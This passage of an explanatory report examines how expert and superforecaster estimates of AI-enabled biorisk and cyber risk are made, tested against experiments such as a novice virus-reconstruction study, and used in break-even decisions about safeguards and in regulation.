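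The 0.3% and the 1.5% come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), a study of large language models (LLMs) and biological weapons. The Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory work. Participants first gave a forecast with no assumptions, then one for each of 13 scenarios in which an evaluation in early 2026 had found a particular capability in LLMs.

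The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The superforecasters' results were similar. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. But when the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

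An expert who gave both figures should have raised her estimate fivefold once she learned that AI had reached that level. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after the o3 result was known, the median for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline. Their question, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, was even slightly broader, because it also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. The two panels may have contained people with different views. People may also overestimate how much a hypothetical test result would change their minds, in which case a company that planned around the 1.5% would have relied on a change in expert estimates that didn't happen.

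The later survey accompanied a laboratory experiment by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Active Site randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet and mid-2025 LLMs, some of which had their biosecurity safeguards removed. The table shows the share of novices that forecasters expected to complete all three core tasks and the share that did.

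| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters had underestimated AI on the virology test, but they overestimated it in the laboratory. Raising every estimate to correct for the first error would have made the second one worse. The virologists did worst, though the differences between the groups were noisy.

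The experiment was also small. The percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, so the data would still fit a real increase of roughly six percentage points, which would nearly double the novices' success rate. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire, SecureBio and RAND later read the transcripts and found that the LLMs had often given incorrect advice. If bad advice contributed to the novices' failures, a more accurate model could help them more.

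Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change was modest, even though they had overestimated the novices' success with LLMs by a factor of five. Much of the risk they were estimating probably didn't depend on novices, since the question also covered accidental leaks and attacks by trained biologists.

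Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the outbreak risk given different results from a repeat of the experiment with newer models. The median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with LLMs succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. On average, it rises by a little over 0.2 percentage points for each additional 10 percentage points of success. A developer could run the experiment on a new model and use these forecasts, made before anyone knew the result, to estimate the risk.

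*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates a steeper rise in risk. If AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and a study of attackers' operations also gave significant results, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report puts this increase at about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies around two million deaths per epidemic. Synthesising influenza is harder than Active Site's core tasks, so enabling an extra 10% of people to do it should add more risk. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median estimates, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

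The 2025 study also estimated the effect of safeguards. Its experts put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, a far more dangerous situation than the one Active Site found. The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also kept their leading models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), and if major economies required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added. A developer can adopt only the model safeguards by itself. The US has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire.

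These figures don't isolate the effect of one company's model. Suppose a company withholds a model that would add 1.2 percentage points to the risk. If there is an 80% chance that a rival will soon release an equally capable model, withholding it prevents only about 0.24 points on average. Every company can make the same calculation, so they may all release their models and add the full 1.2 points. A regulator therefore has reason to act on the total even when no single company does.

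Comparing a forecast that assumes release with one that assumes the model is withheld doesn't isolate the effect of release either, because a company will mostly withhold models that did badly in safety tests. Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving separate estimates for each test result. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations. That is too many for people but manageable for AI forecasters. At least one company tries something similar, but no study has measured how well it works.

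### Splitting an incident into steps

Experts can also estimate the separate steps that lead to an incident, as engineers have done for nuclear reactors since a landmark American study in 1975. SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, has built nine such models of cyberattacks, each for one combination of attacker, target and method. The basic calculation is

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

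SaferAI calculates the chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each step of an attack. It takes the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The team first estimates every factor without AI, then asks cybersecurity experts how the factors would change if attackers had an LLM that could solve benchmark problems up to a given difficulty. It turns the experts' answers into a range of possible values for each factor. A computer repeatedly draws a value from each range and multiplies the values, which gives a range for the yearly loss. Jackson and colleagues report that the team found AI increased the risk across types of attack, in some cases by making attackers more capable and in others by letting them attempt more attacks or letting less skilled people take part.

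A hypothetical example shows how the result depends on the estimates. Attackers make 200 attempts a year, each attempt requires four steps, each step has a 50% chance of success, and each successful attack costs $10 million. If the steps are independent, 6.25% of attempts (0.5⁴) succeed, and the expected loss is $125 million a year.

| Assumption about each step | Attacks that succeed | Yearly loss |
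|---|---|---|
| 50% chance | 6.25% | $125 million |
| 40% chance | 2.56% | $51 million |
| 60% chance | 12.96% | $259 million |
| 80% for half of the attackers, 20% for the other half | 20.56% | $411 million |
| 70% chance, with help from a new AI model | 24.01% | $480 million |

An error of ten percentage points in the same direction on every step halves or doubles the loss. Errors in opposite directions would mostly cancel. With two steps at 40% and two at 60%, the loss is $115 million. But experts who rely on the same benchmark results are likely to err in the same direction.

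The fourth row shows the effect of dependence between steps. The average chance at each step is still 50%, but the skilled attackers tend to pass all four, so the loss is more than three times as high. Experts can account for this if the organiser asks for the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. In this example the correct answers are 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%, because the attackers who remain are increasingly the skilled ones. The product of these figures is the correct chance of passing all four steps.

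A new AI model creates dependence too, since a model that is better at writing malware will probably also be better at hiding it. In the last row, each step becomes only 1.4 times as likely to succeed, but the loss almost quadruples. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume the factors are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. Estimating the dependence is laborious, because 5 factors have 10 pairs that might be correlated and 10 factors have 45.

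Bayesian networks, which Jackson and some of her colleagues have proposed for cyber risk, represent the dependence between factors. A modeller draws each factor as a node, links it to its causes, and gives its probability for every combination of those causes. A factor with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and few of those will have much data to support them.

Both kinds of risk model usually describe a fixed situation, but profitable attacks attract more attackers and costly ones make defenders spend more on security, so the $480 million estimate could be too low or too high. The risk models also cover only the scenarios their builders thought of. Participants in a workshop of 22 experts held by Jackson and colleagues concluded that many current methods may produce lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound can show that an AI model is too dangerous to release, but not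 that it is safe.

One objection to the chain is that the organiser could instead ask experts directly for the yearly loss, given everything known about the model. Experts could then allow for how attackers and defenders react, which the chain leaves out. The chain can also hide disagreement. If experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, which the organiser decided without asking them.

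SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people asked only for a total may each imagine a different attack. Some studies from 1988 to 1996 also found that splitting up a question improved estimates. The team has not yet compared the two methods on AI risk, but it hopes to use both and check the chain against the direct estimates. An organiser could test the methods sooner by randomly assigning experts to one or the other and asking about something that will be known within a year, such as losses from a common type of fraud.

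The chain has a clear advantage for deciding which safeguard to buy. In the invented example, a safeguard that cuts one step from 50% to 25% halves the loss whether attackers make 200 attempts a year or 2,000. Jackson and colleagues point out more generally that two models can give different estimates of the damage and still rank the safeguards in the same order. The Active Site experiment also shows how researchers can test a single step, even if they can't test the whole chain.

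### When disagreement matters

A decision seldom requires an exact probability. Suppose a developer could spend $200 million on a safeguard that would halve the chance of a $100 billion loss. If p is the chance of the loss without the safeguard, the spending pays for itself when

½ × p × $100 billion > $200 million

which means p > 0.4%. More generally,

break-even probability = cost / (share of the risk removed × loss)

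The table shows the expected net gain from the safeguard for three pairs of advisers. In each pair, one adviser's estimate is ten times the other's.

| Estimates | Net gain at the lower estimate | Net gain at the higher estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% and 0.1% | −$195 million | −$150 million | Both would reject it |
| 0.1% and 1% | −$150 million | $300 million | They disagree |
| 1% and 10% | $300 million | $4.8 billion | Both would buy it |

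Only the second pair need to resolve their disagreement, because only their estimates are on opposite sides of 0.4%. Their decision could depend on how they aggregate the estimates. The arithmetic mean of 0.1% and 1% is 0.55%, which justifies the safeguard, but the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 0.32%, which doesn't.

The developer can use the same figures to work out what further research would be worth. If it thinks the two advisers are equally likely to be right, buying the safeguard now has an expected net gain of $75 million. If it could first learn which adviser was right, it would buy the safeguard only if the risk was 1%, and its expected net gain would be half of $300 million, or $150 million. Learning which adviser is right is therefore worth up to $75 million. For the other two pairs it would be worth nothing, because neither answer would change the decision.

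Forecasters on a panel can disagree by enough to change the decision. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the forecasts for a major outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%. If an outbreak caused a $1 trillion loss, a $200 million safeguard that halved the risk for that year would break even at a probability of 0.04%. Its expected benefit would be $25 million at the bottom of the forecast range and $5 billion at the top. The median forecast of 0.3% is well above the break-even point, but at least a quarter of the forecasts were too low to justify the safeguard.

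The other inputs deserve as much scrutiny as the probability. If the $200 million safeguard against the $100 billion loss removed only a tenth of the risk, the break-even probability would rise from 0.4% to 2%. If losses above $100 billion averaged $300 billion, as a heavy tail might imply, it would instead fall from 0.4% to 0.13%. The probability must also cover the whole life of the safeguard. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to 0.5% over five years, which is above the 0.4% break-even probability.

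A company and a government can draw different conclusions from the same forecast. If the company would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion of the damage, it can lose only that much, so its own break-even probability is 4%. At any probability between 0.4% and 4%, the safeguard would benefit society but lose the company money. A more accurate forecast would not lead the company to buy it, though a legal requirement or a larger liability might.

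### The case against using extinction forecasts in policy

The break-even formula gives a meaningful answer only if the probability used in it is meaningful. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are not meaningful. They published the essay in 2024 and reissued it in 2026 with a preface in which they say that today's estimates are no more rigorous.

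They argue that a government must justify a burdensome policy with reasons its citizens can examine. Restricting the open release of AI models, for example, would be a burden, and some people would bear much more of it than others. A probability alone is not enough to justify such a policy. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence.

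A probability estimate can be based on a record of similar events, which statisticians call a reference class. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and their estimates may vary by perhaps 20% depending on the records they choose. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. An estimate can also be based on a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike because they understand how asteroids move, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will affect society. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody has scored enough forecasts of comparable events to show whose judgement to trust.

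Forecasters reply that even events that look unique belong to broader reference classes, an argument Narayanan and Kapoor quote from Philip Tetlock. Although no country had left the euro, a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for geopolitics but hold that extinction from AI is much further from anything that has happened. Their objection is more persuasive than Tetlock's argument here. His method starts from the frequency of similar events and adjusts it, so if the possible starting points differ by a factor of a thousand, the choice among them largely determines the answer.

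Risk modellers such as Jackson and colleagues accept that nobody can show a model to be valid if it has never been tested against real outcomes. But they argue that the models are meant to help prevent those outcomes, so waiting for them would defeat the purpose. They would judge a model by whether it helps people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty. The history of nuclear safety offers some support for this view. The US regulator partly rejected the 1975 reactor study in 1979, but to produce it, engineers had to write down assumptions that others could then criticise and improve. However, nuclear engineers had failure rates for many components, and forecasters of extinction have no comparable data.

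Forecasters can also argue that a government doesn't avoid the problem by refusing to use a probability. If it turns down the $200 million safeguard, it is acting as if the risk were below 0.4%. This is a good argument for calculating the break-even probability, which needs no forecast of the disaster. Officials can then ask whether they have good reason to think the risk is above or below it. But the argument doesn't make a panel's median more reliable, so it answers only part of the objection. Where extinction is at stake, governments have the strongest case for measures that are cheap or that also prevent more ordinary harms, because these are worthwhile at a wide range of probabilities.

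Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower claim than their title suggests. They do not object to extinction forecasts as research, and they think such forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision makers. They write in their preface that quantitative forecasts are generally good, and Narayanan advises LEAP.

The objection is much weaker for incidents that happen often enough to count. Forecasters can use past cases to estimate the chance of break-ins by AI agents, and can check their forecasts within months or a year or two. A regulator could publish the forecasters' track record and use it to defend a policy. AI-related accidents with 50 deaths fall in between, because there are comparable accidents in other industries but few involving AI. The epidemic estimates are closer to the extinction estimates. Experiments can test one step, such as what a novice can do in a laboratory,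 but forecasters must still use judgement to estimate the chance that somebody then uses the skill to kill 100,000 people. Good forecasts of small incidents don't remove the objection to forecasts of extinction, since the two may have different causes.

### Current practice and proposals

Developers already test models before release, but mostly for capabilities. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers signed safety commitments. Companies have since published frameworks that trigger protective measures, such as tighter security or a pause in deployment, when a model crosses a capability threshold. These thresholds are largely qualitative. Jackson and colleagues give the example of "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon, which two companies could interpret differently. A model can cross such a threshold without anyone having estimated the probability of harm.

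Developers and outside evaluators also run experiments like Active Site's to judge how a new model would change the threat. OpenAI simulates deployment to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. These forecasts come closest to being both available in time for a release decision and scored afterwards. They cover frequent misbehaviour, so they can soon be checked against real traffic.

Regulators have begun to demand risk assessments from AI developers. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but does not define the term. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks, which include events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and to publish their assessments. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose safety frameworks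 for severe harms. These rules largely leave the method open, so a developer may be able to comply without giving a probability. An organiser could make forecasts more useful under SB 53 by copying the law's thresholds into a question. LEAP's question used almost the same threshold for deaths, but its threshold for damage was a hundred times as high.

Other uses are still proposals. The Forecasting Research Institute presents the conditional forecasts on its AIRO dashboard as a way to study policies. Astral Codex Ten suggests that accurate AI forecasters could soon inform policy and grant-making among people concerned with AI safety, who are easier to persuade than politicians. Participants in the workshop named insurers as a possible model for organisations that combine technical knowledge with standard evaluations.

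Insurance would have an advantage because a premium implies a probability. An insurer that charges $1 million a year to cover a $100 million loss will lose money on average if the annual chance of a claim exceeds 1%, even before its other costs. If incidents were common, the insurer would soon find out whether its estimate was too low. But if many customers used the same model, it might collect premiums for years before a flaw in that model led to all the claims at once.

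Whoever produces the estimates may benefit from a particular answer. Some participants wanted developers to build the basic risk models and independent evaluators to challenge those models. Participants also warned against letting the same organisation advise a developer and later audit it. They considered a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines independently built models, but noted that pressure from governments had made its conclusions too cautious. Companies with a model to sell could put similar pressure on a panel for AI.

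### What to publish with the number

To act on an estimate, a reader needs to know what it covers, how much the forecasters disagreed and whether it is still current, and a single percentage doesn't show any of this. The survey by Parry and colleagues can serve as an example of a fuller entry.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will a human-caused disease outbreak, deliberate or accidental, cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage in 2028? |
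| Estimate and range | 0.3%, with the middle half of forecasts from 0.005% to 1%. After the laboratory results, 0.2% |
| Forecasters | 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, of whom 65 answered the second survey |
| Record | They expected 27% of novices with LLMs to succeed, and 5.2% did. They have no record on outbreaks of this size |
| Aggregation rule | Median, with equal weights |
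| Expiry | When a repeat of the experiment reports, when a much more capable model appears, or at the end of 2026, whichever comes first |

A reader who sees the full question won't mistake the estimate for the risk from AI alone. The range shows whether the forecasts fall on both sides of her break-even probability, which she couldn't tell from the median. The forecasters' track record should come from questions as similar as possible to this one, since a good score on elections or benchmark results would be weak support for an estimate about epidemics. With the aggregation rule and the individual forecasts, she can also check whether a different rule would change her decision.

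The expiry entry is a suggestion. Most workshop participants thought that fixed dates alone were not enough and that new evidence should prompt an update. Such evidence could be a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or the failure of an important assumption. Someone then has to list the assumptions behind an estimate and watch for news that contradicts them. A final date is still useful in case nobody does. The 2025 biorisk study appeared in July, about three months after o3 had reached the test level that most of its participants expected after 2030. If the study's 0.3% baseline had carried an expiry condition tied to that test, readers would have known to ask the experts again before using it.
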